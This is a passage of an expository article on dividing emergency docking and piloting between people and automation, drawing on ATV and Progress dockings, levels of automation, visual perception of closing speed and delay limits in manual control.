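# Dividing emergency piloting and docking between people and machines when the person can oversee but not fly the manoeuvre

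## The problem and the terms it needs

Function allocation is the design decision about which of a system's functions to give to people and which to machines. In aviation and spaceflight, this decision is especially hard for emergencies in which the pilot understands the goal and can judge the outcome, but cannot see finely enough, react fast enough or stay conscious long enough to fly the manoeuvre. A machine must then make at least some of the control inputs, and the designers must decide which ones, when it starts making them, what the pilot does meanwhile, and what happens if the machine fails.

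A person who cannot execute a manoeuvre may still be well able to oversee it, so it helps to separate the two tasks. Executing a manoeuvre means making the continuous control inputs that carry it out. Overseeing it means setting its goal and limits, following its progress, and approving, stopping or redirecting it.

The Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), a cargo ship of about 20 tonnes, shows the separation between overseeing and flying unusually clearly. The European Space Agency (ESA) flew it to the International Space Station between 2008 and 2014 with nobody on board. According to ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control*, the station's astronauts had no part in piloting it. They followed its approach on a video screen because they could not see it from a window, and they had a panel of 16 buttons. Samantha Cristoforetti, an ESA astronaut who had just passed her exam in monitoring the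 docking, wrote on ESA's ATV blog that there was no way to take manual control and bring the ship in.

A photograph in ESA's *Doing what ATV does best* (2014) shows her colleague Alexander Gerst doing this work in August 2014. The last ATV is a few metres from the station, and Gerst is holding a plastic ruler against the screen to check its speed. The panel has a large red abort button. Gerst knew what the ship had to do, could tell if it was coming in too fast, and could send it away, but he could not steer it.

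Gerst was healthy but could not fly the manoeuvre because the engineers had chosen not to give the crew a control stick. In an emergency, the pilot may instead be prevented by poor eyesight, slow reactions or reduced blood supply to the brain, but the work left to the person is much the same in both cases.

A spacecraft that cannot carry out commands poses a different problem, because passing control between pilot and computer does not restore failed thrusters. When Boeing's Starliner capsule approached the station on its first crewed flight in 2024, five thrusters failed. According to NASA's report on the flight, as quoted in The Space Review, the capsule could no longer move forward and so could not dock until some of the thrusters recovered.

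### A docking from far to near

Controllers bring a ship like ATV in by stages. ATV's radio link with the station opened at 40 to 50 km, and from then on the astronauts saw the ship's data and could order it to steer clear. The ship then stopped and waited at a series of hold points. Charlotte, who blogged for ESA from the ATV control centre in Toulouse during the third mission, put them at 2.5 km, 250 m, 20 m and 12 m. At each one the ship moved on only if the control centre sent a "GO".

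The timetable that Spaceflight Now published for the first ATV docking, in April 2008, shows the pace of the approach, though its distances differ slightly from those of the third mission. The ship was to leave its outer hold point, 3.5 km behind the station, and take 40 minutes to reach the next one at 249 m, moving at about walking speed. It would wait there for 37 minutes while its close-range optical instruments came on, then take 21 minutes to close to 19 m. After two more holds, it would cover the last 11 m in three minutes, at an average of roughly 6 cm per second.

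The crew's role changed with the ship's distance from the station. Over the last 250 m, they checked on video that the ship stayed inside an approach corridor lined up with the port, and controllers commanded the last few metres only after the astronauts authorised them. If something failed more than 20 m out, the crew's main duty was to report it, since controllers on the ground still had time to choose the best response. Closer than that, the crew could act themselves. They had four commands: HOLD stopped the ship, RETREAT sent it back to the previous hold point, ESCAPE drove it away from the station altogether, and ABORT did the same as ESCAPE through separate hardware and software, in case the main computers had failed. Cristoforetti wrote in her log, published by ESA, that the crew had to recognise a deviation and react within a few seconds.

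Docking continues after first contact. On ATV, the head of an extended probe made the first mechanical connection. The probe then retracted by about half a metre, pulling the ship in until hooks could close around the joint. This sequence took about 20 minutes. ESA explains that if capture stops halfway, the ship is held only by its probe and has no rigid connection to the station, so the station cannot use its attitude control and has to drift until someone solves the problem.

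Newer ports replace the probe with a ring and guide petals, but they also work in two stages. In soft capture, the rings meet, push each other into line and latch. In hard capture, 12 pairs of hooks pull the joint tight and seal it. NASA's *International Docking System Standard (IDSS) Interface Definition Document (IDD)* (2022) sets out a common design for such ports, agreed by the station's partner agencies. It includes the following limits for when two ports first touch.

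| Quantity at first contact | Limit |
|---|---|
| Closing rate (speed along the docking axis) | 0.05 to 0.10 m/s |
| Sideways speed | 0.04 m/s |
| Sideways offset between the two ports | 0.10 m |
| Pitch and yaw error, combined | 4.0° |
| Roll error | 4.0° |
| Pitch and yaw rate, combined | 0.20° per second |
| Roll rate | 0.20° per second |

These are recommended design values, and designers may adjust the closing rate for vehicles of different mass. The closing rate has a minimum as well as a maximum, presumably because the rings need some push to align and latch. The mechanism should cope with all the limits at once, with one exception concerning rotation. In the standard's 25-tonne design case, the port lies 5.4 m from the ship's centre of gravity, so a turn of 0.20° per second moves the port sideways at nearly 2 cm per second. That is almost half the sideways allowance, even if the ship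 isn't drifting. The standard therefore also caps the combination of drift and turning.

A ship of up to 25 tonnes has to arrive within about a hand's width of the centre line, at a small fraction of walking speed and with almost no rotation. The designers decide whether a pilot or a computer brings it there. The standard does not cover operating procedures or off-nominal situations.

### Dividing the work

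The best-known guide to this choice is a list of what people do better and what machines do better, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951 and reprinted in full in Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003). According to the list, people are better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from cases to a rule), and exercising judgement. The machines of the day were better at responding quickly to control signals, applying large forces smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once.

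A designer who follows the Fitts list compares people and machines on each function and assigns it to whichever performs it better. Inagaki contrasts this with two other traditional strategies. One is to automate whatever technology can handle and leave the rest to people, and the other is to automate only where a machine costs less than an operator. Critics object mainly that the Fitts list is too general, but it is still the usual starting point.

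ATV's division of work closely follows the reasoning in *Automated Rendezvous and Docking of Spacecraft*, a textbook on the subject. The textbook explains that the limits of the radio link rule out complete control from the ground. Near the target, the onboard system therefore has to control position, speed and attitude by itself, start each manoeuvre at the right time, detect failures and recover from them, and run the mating sequence. Remote operators are better at recognising and assessing situations that nobody predicted, and they can draw on far more information and computing power.

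Docking is too large a task to assign entirely to either the person or the machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), whose scheme Inagaki adopts, divide functions into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. A designer can automate each class to a different degree.

In the ATV docking, both the ship and the crew acquired information. The ship had its own optical sensors, while the crew had a camera on the station, a target on the ship's nose and a few figures from its telemetry. Both also analysed that information, with the ship's computers working out position and speed from their measurements and Gerst working out speed from a ruler and the picture on his screen. People and machines shared the selection of decisions. People decided whether the ship should leave each hold point and which of the four commands to send if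 it strayed, though the onboard systems could also choose an evasive manoeuvre on their own. The machine handled all the implementation, since only the ship's computers could fire its thrusters in the right pattern.

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) in an airliner has a very different profile. It detects the other aircraft, predicts the conflict and picks a manoeuvre, which it announces as "climb, climb, climb". The pilot should begin the climb within five seconds. In the form that Inagaki describes, TCAS automates the first three classes but cannot move the controls. A person has to implement the manoeuvre, so the system is little use if the pilot has passed out.

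### How far the machine goes on its own

For any of these classes a designer also has to choose a level of automation, a position on a scale from full human control to full machine control. Sheridan and Verplank devised the usual scale in 1978. In simplified form it runs:

1. The person does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
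4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

Only levels 5, 6 and 7 of the scale can work for a pilot who can oversee the manoeuvre but not fly it. Levels 1 to 4 require the person to carry out the action. From level 8 upwards, the pilot may never learn what the machine has done, and nobody can oversee an action they do not know about.

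In practice, these three levels differ in what happens when the person does nothing. At level 5 the machine waits. At level 6 it goes ahead, so silence counts as consent. At level 7 it has already acted, and the person can only respond to the result.

The ATV docking included something close to levels 5, 6 and 7. Leaving a hold point was level 5, because the ship stayed there without a "GO." Between hold points, the ship kept approaching unless someone stopped it, which resembles level 6. Strictly, a level 6 veto comes before the machine acts, whereas the crew interrupted an approach already under way, but they could still prevent contact, which was the event that mattered. The veto window is the period in which a person can stop an automatic action before it takes effect. After the last hold point, it lasted at most about three minutes. The ship's own safety systems worked at level 7 if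 they broke off an approach, because the crew would see the ship backing away and find out why afterwards.

Level 5 suits a docking because a spacecraft can usually stop and wait at a hold point. An aeroplane diving towards the ground cannot wait, and if its pilot is unconscious, a machine that needs approval will never act. The designer then has to consider level 6 or 7.

### Sharing, trading and supervising

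The scale describes how independent the machine is. Designers also need to say whether person and machine work together or in turns.

Sharing control means that the person and the machine work on the same function at the same time. In Space Shuttle landings, for example, the pilot flew the approach by hand while a fly-by-wire system, a computer between the stick and the control surfaces, filtered every input. Sim, Cummings and Smith (2008), in *Past, present and future implications of human supervisory control in space missions*, trace part of that filtering to a 1977 test flight on which the pilot's corrections and the vehicle's responses amplified each other into an oscillation. Engineers added a filter to prevent this, but an oscillation occurred again on one of the early missions, and they had to adjust the system further.

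Trading of control means that a person and a machine take turns being responsible for a function. Airline crews do this on every flight. In Inagaki's example, pilots usually handle both the lateral and the vertical path during takeoff. They may give the vertical path to the automation during the climb, often hand over both during cruise, and may take one back for the descent or landing.

A failure can also force the trade. Russia's Progress cargo ships normally dock automatically but have a remote manual backup. In July 2009 one ship's radar guidance failed to line up, and the station's commander, Gennady Padalka, took over about ten minutes before docking and steered it in from inside the station, according to The Register's *Space freighter flipped to manual for ISS dock* (2009). In March 2026 an antenna on another Progress failed to deploy soon after launch, two days before the planned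 docking. Live Science's *Russian rocket en route to ISS suffers major antenna glitch* reports NASA's announcement that the cosmonaut Sergey Kud-Sverchkov would fly the ship in if the antenna stayed stuck. The antenna stayed stuck, and Zak's *Progress MS-33 to re-supply the ISS* records a successful manual docking. Any such trade also requires a person or machine with decision authority, the right to decide whether and when control passes.

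ATV's crew could not make that trade. They had supervisory control, which Sim and colleagues define as a person interacting intermittently with a computer, giving it commands and receiving feedback from the process it controls. The idea is as old as crewed spaceflight. Some of Apollo's engineers at first believed they could build a spacecraft so automatic that the astronauts would only have to decide whether to abort, but the astronauts fought for a larger role.

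Supervisory control normally involves five functions: planning the task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring what it does, intervening when the plan is complete or the computer needs help, and learning from the result. For ATV, controllers on the ground did most of the planning and teaching, and shared the monitoring and intervening with the crew. As for learning, ESA's *Rendezvous and docking* describes two demonstration days before the first docking, when both groups sent the ship commands to check that it carried them out. On the second day, the astronauts ordered an ESCAPE when the ship was close to the station, and the ship withdrew to a safe distance.

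## Perception: what a pilot cannot see and a sensor can

To dock safely, a pilot has to know how far away the target is and how fast the gap is closing. In space there is no road surface or row of trees to judge either against. *Three-Dimensional Motion Perception* distinguishes cues that need two eyes from cues that work with one. A pilot who steers by a camera cannot use the two-eyed cues, because both eyes see the same flat picture. The main cue left is looming, the growth of an object's image as it approaches.

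### Judging speed from a growing image

A target of width *s* at distance *d* takes up an angle of about *s/d* radians in the pilot's view. If it approaches at speed *v*, that angle grows at about *s·v/d²* radians per second. Because the distance is squared, the image grows four times as fast at half the distance, even though the speed is the same. For a target 4 m wide, closing at 1 m/s, the formula gives these values:

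| Distance | Apparent width | Growth per second | Growth as a share of width | Time to contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 1.1° | 0.006° | 0.5% | 200 s |
| 100 m | 2.3° | 0.02° | 1% | 100 s |
| 50 m | 4.6° | 0.09° | 2% | 50 s |
| 20 m | 11° | 0.6° | 5% | 20 s |

At 200 m, the image takes about a minute to widen by half a degree, roughly the width of the full Moon, but at 20 m it takes less than a second.

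How much growth a person can notice depends partly on how long they watch. *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses* (Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 22 people watched the back of a car on a screen, as it would look from 20 or 40 m behind. After a short delay the image began to grow as if the car were braking, either gently or twice as hard, and the participants pressed a key as soon as they saw it coming closer. When the image grew slowly, they noticed at a lower rate of growth than when it grew quickly. This contradicts the usual assumption in road-safety research, which lawyers also rely on in accident cases, that people notice an approach once the image grows faster than some fixed rate. In the model that fitted best, the brain adds up the evidence of growth over time and responds when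 the total is large enough.

Docking from 200 m is harder than this. If the car was 1.8 m wide, its image would have been growing faster than 0.006° per second about a quarter of a second into even the gentlest of the four approaches, so the participants were almost certainly reacting to faster growth than a pilot sees at 200 m. If the brain does add up evidence in this way, someone who keeps watching should still notice the approach eventually. But noticing that a target is getting closer is much easier than telling whether it is closing at 1.0 or 1.3 m/s.

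The eye has one shortcut for judging the time left before contact, which equals the image's size divided by its rate of growth. Psychologists call this ratio tau. *Adaptive driver following model that integrates perception process and driving behavior* derives the same relationship for a driver following another car. The other car's width cancels out, so the driver does not need to know it. People are fairly good at using tau. *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories* cites experiments by Regan and Hamstra in which people could tell two values of tau apart when they differed by about 7 to 13%.

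For docking, though, tau has two drawbacks. It works only if the target's image grows fast enough to see (*Visual, auditory, and audiovisual time-to-collision estimation among participants with age-related macular degeneration*), and far from the target it often doesn't. Tau also gives the time left but not the speed. A ship 200 m away at 1 m/s and a ship 20 m away at 0.1 m/s are both 200 seconds from contact, but the faster one needs ten times the deceleration to stop in time.

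A pilot who knows the target's true width can measure the image instead of judging it by eye, as Alexander Gerst did with a plastic ruler during the last ATV docking. The image's width gives the distance, and two readings a known time apart give the speed. If each reading could be wrong by 2%, the error at 200 m is 4 m. If the ship closes at 1 m/s and the pilot takes the second reading after ten seconds, the ship has moved 10 m but the two errors together could come to almost 8 m, so the speed estimate is nearly worthless. After a full minute, the ship has moved 60 m and the combined error is about 7 m, which is tolerable if the pilot has time to wait. At 10 m, the same 2% is only 20 cm, and Gerst's ship was just a few metres away.

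### What the sensors measure

A radar measures range by timing how long a radio signal takes to reach the target and return. Each extra metre adds about 6.7 billionths of a second. The target's motion also shifts the frequency of the returning signal, and for a given transmitter the size of the shift depends only on the closing rate. If the signal is strong enough, a radar can measure the closing rate directly at 6 km, where a pilot has almost no visual cues for judging it.

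Laser ranging uses light in the same way. Its beam is much narrower than a radar's, so it also gives the target's direction precisely. It works best when the target carries reflectors that send the light straight back.

A camera measures angles. In pose estimation, software finds recognisable points on the target, such as the corners of a docking marker, and calculates which position and orientation would make them appear where they do in the picture. This is much less accurate at long range. For a camera with 1,000 pixels across a 20° field of view, a target 4 m wide covers about 57 pixels at 200 m, and a one-pixel error in that width makes the range wrong by about 3.5 m. At 20 m the target covers about 570 pixels, and the same error makes the range wrong by only 3.5 cm. Sideways position can be measured more precisely, since one pixel at 200 m corresponds to only 7 cm.

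The last stage of docking requires precise speed measurements. The docking standard's range for closing rate at first contact is only 5 cm per second wide, so an error that large could make a ship at one end of the range appear to be at the other. Designers usually combine several sensors because none is best over the whole approach. NASA's *Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Handbook Part 1*, written for Space Shuttle crews, covers a radar, a star tracker, an optical alignment sight and closed-circuit television.

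Each type of sensor has different weaknesses. A radar is useless if its antenna doesn't unfold, and its transmissions may disturb other equipment. A laser may pick up a reflection from the wrong surface. Cameras depend on light, and a spacecraft in low orbit goes through a full cycle of day and night about every 90 minutes. The Sun can shine straight into the lens, shiny foil can create glare that looks like an edge, and a shadow can hide the points that the software needs.

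Even in good light, a spacecraft's shape can make its orientation ambiguous in a camera image. A plain cylinder looks the same however far it has rolled about its long axis, and a box with similar faces may match several orientations equally well. The software may then report a precise pose that is completely wrong. Docking targets carry distinctive markings partly to prevent this. An uncooperative spacecraft has no working radio link or docking markers, so the software has to compare the picture with a stored model of the whole vehicle or build a model from successive pictures. If the spacecraft is also rotating, its lit side and visible features keep changing.

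### Kurs and TORU

Kurs, the radar system that normally guides Russia's Progress cargo ships, supplies their position, range and closing rate. TORU is the remote manual backup. According to *Collision in Space*, a human-factors analysis from NASA's Ames Research Center, the operator has one hand controller for rotation and another for straight-line movement. A radio link carries the commands to the ship's thrusters, and a television camera on the ship sends back the view ahead.

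TORU began as a short-range backup to Kurs. On the Russian station Mir, flight rules required the crew to abandon a docking if Kurs failed more than 1 km out, and before 1997 cosmonauts had taken over only within 200 m. But Kurs came from Ukraine, each mission used up one set, and after the Soviet Union broke up the price rose beyond what Russia could afford. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* describes how the Russians began to replace Kurs with TORU, and then had to find out whether a person could fly the ship from much further away.

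### Progress M-34, June 1997

The first long-range test, on 4 March 1997, nearly ended in a collision. Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliev, took control of a Progress at 8 km, the maximum range of its television link, but no picture appeared on his monitor. He abandoned the docking and steered the ship past Mir using what he and his crewmates could see through the windows. They guessed that it missed by between 30 and 200 m. Investigators later suspected that a wrong setting or interference from the Kurs radar had prevented the picture from appearing.

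Controllers repeated the test with Progress M-34 on 25 June and turned Kurs off to rule out interference. This also removed Tsibliev's range and closing-rate readings. The crew had hand-held laser rangefinders, but Progress wasn't visible from Mir's windows when they needed to use them, so Tsibliev had to judge its speed from the television picture alone.

He took control at 6 km, with the ship closing at an estimated 6.5 m/s instead of the planned 5.0 m/s. The plan called for him to brake when Mir's image reached certain sizes against a grid on the screen. He could judge the ship's position roughly from the grid, but the braking schedule worked only at the planned speed, because a ship that started too fast would still be too fast after the same burns. *Collision in Space* describes his control as largely open-loop, meaning that he followed the plan without reliably measuring the effect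 of his commands. He also had instructions to save fuel, which discouraged extra braking.

Anyone would have found it hard to see the excess speed. If Mir was about 30 m across, its image at 6 km would have grown by about 0.0003° per second in a direct view. A monitor enlarges or shrinks these angles, but the growth is still tiny. Tsibliev's crewmate Michael Foale, a NASA astronaut, explained that the image did not change size fast enough to reveal the excess speed. The camera also looked down on Mir against moving clouds, and NASA's *Progress Collision* recounts Tsibliev saying afterwards that the station looked very similar to the clouds.

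Tsibliev had to keep turning the ship to hold Mir in the camera's narrow field of view. This added to the confusion, because a turn looks much like sideways drift on the screen. The thrusters that turned the ship could also push it forward, adding to a closing rate that was already too high.

According to *Collision in Space*, Tsibliev realised the problem about 250 m from the station and a minute before impact, which implies a closing rate of roughly 4 m/s. A cautious American rule of thumb limits the closing rate to 0.1% of the range per second, or 0.25 m/s at that distance, though studies had shown that trained operators could handle rates like those in the Russian plan. Tsibliev braked continuously and tried to pass below the station. The ship hit the solar arrays and hull of the Spektr module at about 3 m/s and punctured it. He told the ground that the ship had come in very fast and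 he could not stop it (NASA, 1997). The crew had an estimated 28 minutes before they would have to leave, and they closed the hatch to Spektr after about 11.

Energia, the company that owned Mir and oversaw its operation, mainly blamed the commander, Tsibliev. Its representative Ryumin presented its findings to NASA that September (*Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR Flight Readiness Review*, 1997), before a separate committee under the academician Utkin had finished its work. He said Tsibliev's two main errors were starting to brake late and not cancelling the ship's sideways speed. According to Ryumin, the ship was moving too fast both forwards and sideways at 400 m, and Tsibliev decided to continue anyway.

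The Ames analysis gives three immediate causes. The initial closing rate was high, it was recognised late, and the final avoidance manoeuvre was wrong. Later simulations showed that the ship would have missed the station in many of the alternatives tested, including one in which Tsibliev did nothing. In other simulations, some cosmonauts who attempted a similar approach missed the port or hit the station, while one braked successfully, partly by ignoring the instructions. Many of these runs gave the ship an unrealistically displaced centre of mass, which made it harder to control, so they are weak evidence of how other pilots would have done on the day.

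In both accounts Tsibliev braked too late, but they differ on what he could have known. Saying that he decided at 400 m to continue suggests that he recognised the excessive speed, which the poor picture and missing range data make doubtful. Training and fatigue probably mattered too. He had last used the TORU simulator four months earlier and had had two days of rest since then.

Ryumin admitted that the test had not used all the onboard instruments for independent monitoring, and that additional constraints would have kept it safe. He also said he had been wrong to agree to leave out the flight engineer. Energia's findings therefore support some of the criticism of the test's design, even though they put the commander's errors first.

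### Progress MS-33, March 2026

Almost 29 years later, a cosmonaut again had to fly a Progress in by hand. After Progress MS-33 launched on 22 March 2026, one of its two Kurs antennas got stuck. The ship needed that antenna to dock automatically, according to Interfax's *Russia's Progress MS-33 resupply ship manually docks with ISS* (2026). It could still fly most of the way by itself.

*Progress MS-33 docks at ISS* (Zak, 2026) shows how much the automation did before the handover. The ship made six engine burns, beginning almost 500 km from the station, then flew around to line up with its port and stopped. Sergey Kud-Sverchkov, the station's commander, had tested TORU about 20 minutes earlier and now switched to it as the primary mode. Mission control cleared him to approach after a wait of about four minutes. Controllers had planned another stop at 30 m but dropped it, and the ship stopped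 briefly at 3 m instead. It made contact at 16:40 Moscow time.

NASA had announced a handover at 200 m, but Kud-Sverchkov gave the distance as 180 m in TASS's *Командир МКС рассказал, как прошла ручная стыковка корабля «Прогресс» со станцией* (2026). He said that the ship responded crisply to the controls, much as it had in the simulator, and that any nerves were slight and came only at the start.

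Kud-Sverchkov flew from the TORU panel in the station's Zvezda module, according to NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026). The equipment there includes hand controllers and a display called Simvol-TS, according to NASA's *Krikalev works with the TORU teleoperated control system in the SM* (2005). TORU shows its operator the view from the approaching ship, so he would have watched the docking port grow on a screen, much as Tsibliev had watched Mir. Neither he nor Zak mentions whether the display also showed range or closing rate.

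Tsibliev and Kud-Sverchkov each had control for about 16 minutes, during which Tsibliev's ship covered 6 km and Kud-Sverchkov's covered 180 m. Kud-Sverchkov's ship, Progress MS-33, averaged about 0.25 m/s from the clearance to contact, including the stop. At the start of such an approach, the image grows by roughly 0.14% of its width per second. During Tsibliev's last 250 m, it grew at more than ten times that rate. Kud-Sverchkov was therefore probably no better able to judge speed by eye. His advantage was that his ship began at a standstill at a known distance, so any closing rate came mostly from his own commands, and a small error would take minutes to become dangerous.

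He also had two days' notice. He explained before the docking, in Lenta.ru's *«Прогресс МС-33» пристыкуют к МКС в ручном режиме* (2026), that the crew already expected automatic docking to be impossible and would take control on mission control's instruction, without waiting for a failure message. Cosmonauts still train for less favourable cases. In August, two members of the next crew, Sergei Teteryatnikov and Arutyun Kiviryan, each practised four manual dockings at different ports (Jin, *Если автоматика подведёт*, 2026).

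### Separating perception from control

Under the scheme of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, a designer can automate perception and leave the controls with the pilot. A range and closing-rate display would have shown Tsibliev at 6 km that his ship was 1.5 m/s too fast, while leaving all the flying to him. The 1997 test instead removed both automatic measurement and automatic control, so he had to do both himself.

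Progress MS-33 shows another way to make up for poor perception, which is to have the machine stop the ship at a known distance before the pilot takes over. That is much easier than taking over a ship already moving at several metres per second. It works only if the automatic guidance lasts long enough to bring the ship to that point. If the guidance fails further out, the pilot needs a separate source of range data.

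A person can also check a machine's measurements by eye, provided that what they see doesn't come from the same sensor. If an ATV's sensors were wrong, the figures it sent to the crew's screen could be wrong in the same way, and comparing them with the ship's behaviour would reveal little. The picture came from the station's own camera, so the measurement Gerst took from it with a ruler did not depend on the ship's sensors.

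TORU can provide a similar check on Kurs. A photograph published by NASA (2024) shows the cosmonaut Oleg Kononenko at the TORU panel, monitoring a Progress as it docked automatically. Kurs measures with radio waves and the operator watches a television picture, so glare in the camera does not affect Kurs. If the ship steered by that camera, glare could affect both the software and the operator. The operator might still recognise the glare, but would have no second measurement to rely on.

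Designers who use two kinds of sensor have to test them while both are running. In March 1997 investigators suspected that the radar had disturbed the video, and in June the attempt to protect the video left the pilot without radar. Designers also have to check that an observer can see the approach at the right moment, since a rangefinder at a window doesn't help when the ship is out of view.

The crew's eyesight was more useful after the collision than before it. The flight engineer, Aleksandr Lazutkin, had seen through a window where the ship struck, so the crew knew which module to seal. The impact had also set Mir spinning, and the computer and instruments that could have measured the spin were not working. Foale estimated the rate by holding his thumb up against the stars at a window in the airlock, and ground controllers used his estimate to fire Mir's engines and stop the spin. NASA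 put the initial rotation at about 1° per second, more than 150 times faster than the image of a 4 m target grows at 200 m, and Foale had a fixed background of stars to measure it against.

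## Timing and precision: when human control is too slow

Accurate readings of range and speed help only if the pilot has time to use them. The time budget compares the time that a response needs with the time left before the outcome is settled:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + vehicle's response time < time left

The first three terms depend on the person. The fourth covers what happens after the pilot moves the controls, such as an engine gaining thrust or a ship slowing down. If the left side is larger, even a skilled pilot cannot recover in time, and the designers have to shorten one of the terms or give the job to a machine.

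For a ship that has to stop before contact, the fourth term is easy to calculate. At distance *d* and closing rate *v*, contact is *d/v* seconds away. If the thrusters slow the ship at a steady rate *a*, stopping takes *v/a* seconds, but the ship covers only half the distance it would have covered at *v*. Braking therefore uses up *v/2a* of the seconds before contact, which leaves the pilot *d/v − v/2a* seconds.

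Progress M-34 was about 250 m and one minute from Mir when Vasily Tsibliev recognised the danger. If the ship slowed steadily over that minute to the 3 m/s at which it struck, it began at about 5.3 m/s and lost 0.04 m/s every second. At that rate, it would have needed more than 350 m to stop. These figures are rough because Tsibliev was also trying to steer below the station, but they suggest that even an instant reaction would not have stopped the ship in time. Most of the available time had passed before he noticed the problem, after watching the screen for about 15 minutes.

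### Prepared and surprised responses

People respond fastest when they know what signal to expect and what to do about it. In one laboratory task, a professional instructor pilot used a small stick to keep a wandering marker centred on a screen. His stick movements followed the marker's by about 0.14 s, which was the time he took to notice each movement and respond, since he had nothing to decide. When the stick controlled the marker's acceleration instead of its speed, he had to anticipate where the marker was going, and the delay rose to 0.43 s. The engineers estimated these delays by sliding one trace over another until they matched. They tested only one highly trained person, so the figures are closer to a best case than an average.

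A surprised pilot also has to work out what has happened, perhaps discard a wrong first explanation, and then remember the right procedure. The collision-avoidance system TCAS allows a pilot five seconds to begin a climb. That is a design allowance, not a measured reaction time, but it is more than ten times the longer of the instructor's two delays. Taking over from automation that has just failed can take even longer. A rejected takeoff or a pull-up close to the ground may leave only a few seconds for all four terms.

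Training can prepare pilots to respond to some surprises, but it takes a lot of practice. According to Sim and colleagues, a Space Shuttle pilot typically made 600 practice landings in a specially adapted business jet before a first spaceflight, and a commander usually made several thousand. They also used these flights to rehearse emergencies in which the onboard automation might not work properly. Crews can only train this way for emergencies that somebody has anticipated.

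### Steering with a delay

The time budget works well for a single action such as braking or aborting, but steering is a continuous loop in which the pilot sees an error, corrects it, sees the result and corrects again. A delay in this loop can make a correction arrive so late that it pushes the vehicle the wrong way.

The standard description of this loop is the crossover model, developed by the American control engineer Duane McRuer. People adapt to whatever they are steering. With a vehicle whose speed follows the stick, a pilot simply moves the stick in proportion to the error. With one that takes longer to respond, the pilot also reacts to how fast the error is changing. Because of this adaptation, the pilot and vehicle together behave in much the same way across many different vehicles. They reduce the error at a rate proportional to its size a moment earlier:

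*de/dt = −ω · e(t − T)*

Here *e* is the error and *T* is the effective time delay, the total time between a change in the vehicle's state and the effect of the controller's response. It includes delays from the pilot's brain and muscles, the control computers and any radio link. The crossover frequency, *ω*, measures how aggressively the pilot corrects. At 0.5 radians per second, for example, a 10 cm error produces a correction of 5 cm per second. The loop can largely remove disturbances slower than the crossover frequency but does little about faster ones. Engineers call this system an integrator with a delay because the corrections add up over time.

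Without a delay, the error would shrink smoothly however hard the pilot corrected. The delay means that the pilot goes on correcting for a while after the error has gone, overshoots, and has to come back. The equation allows a swing that neither grows nor dies away when the delay is exactly a quarter of the swing's period, or *ω* × *T* = π/2 (about 1.57). The swings die out if *ω* × *T* is below that value and grow if it is above.

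| Effective time delay | Highest stable crossover frequency | Period of the swing at that limit | Highest crossover frequency with no swing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 5.2 rad/s | 1.2 s | 1.2 rad/s |
| 1.3 s | 1.2 rad/s | 5.2 s | 0.28 rad/s |

The first row might describe a skilled pilot in a responsive vehicle. The second adds one second of lag, perhaps from a slow computer or a relayed radio signal, which cuts the limit to less than a quarter. Pilots need to stay well below the limit, because close to it even a small error takes many swings to disappear. The last column shows where swinging stops altogether, when *ω* × *T* falls to about 0.37.

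A longer delay also makes it harder to follow a moving target. Suppose a docking port sways irregularly, no faster than about once a minute, and the pilot corrects as hard as possible without causing any swing. In the model, the typical tracking error is about 5% of the port's motion with a delay of 0.3 s and about 20% with a delay of 1.3 s. If the port typically moves 20 cm from its average position, the error is 1 cm or 4 cm. Both are well within the docking standard's 10 cm limit, so a pilot might manage with either delay. If the port swayed much faster, a pilot with the 1.3 s delay could not keep up.

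Mars rovers are an extreme case. Caldwell, Nyre-Yu and Hill, in *Advances in Human-Automation Collaboration, Coordination and Dynamic Function Allocation*, give the one-way signal delay as 4 to 22 minutes, so a driver on Earth would wait at least eight minutes to see the effect of a command. At the limit of stability, a rover steered this way would take about half an hour to swing from side to side and back. Drivers instead send the rover waypoints and a desired end state, and it uses stereo images to avoid obstacles. People still choose what it should study, since that decision can wait for the next radio contact.

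### Vehicles that do not stay put

So far, the error has stayed constant when the pilot does nothing. In an unstable vehicle it grows by itself, just as a broom balanced on a palm falls faster the further it leans. Suppose the error grows at a rate of *λ* times its current size, where *λ* is the divergence rate, and the pilot applies a correction proportional to the error they see.

The pilot's correction has to be strong enough to overcome the divergence, but not so strong that the delay in responding turns it into an oscillation. As the divergence rate *λ* rises, the range of corrections that work narrows from both ends, and it closes at *λ* = 1/*T*, where *T* is the delay. Beyond that point, the pilot cannot hold the vehicle, however strong or weak the correction.

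With a delay of 0.3 s, the divergence rate must stay below 3.3 per second, so an uncorrected error must take at least 0.21 s to double. With a delay of 1.3 s, the limit is 0.77 per second and the error must take at least 0.9 s to double. A pilot who also reacts to how fast the error is growing can go somewhat beyond these limits, but needs to see that growth clearly.

Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966), in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, devised a test of this limit. A person had to steady a simulated vehicle while the equipment automatically made it more and more unstable, until they lost control. The researchers checked their assumptions against control theory and measurements of operators' responses, and found that the point at which people lost control depended mainly on their effective time delay. Such a test measures how much instability a person can handle in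 practice, without timing each response separately.

The instructor pilot in the laboratory task also flew an unstable version, with a divergence rate of 2 per second, so an uncorrected error would have doubled in about a third of a second. He kept it under control, and his delay fell to about 0.07 s, half his delay with the stable version. People seem to respond faster when they have to, but that shortens only the human part of the delay. With an extra second of lag in the link, the same vehicle would have been far beyond the limit for simple proportional control, however quick he was.

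### Pilot-induced oscillation

In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's corrections keep the vehicle swinging. Each correction is a sensible response to what the pilot sees, but it takes effect when the vehicle is already swinging back, so it adds to the next swing.

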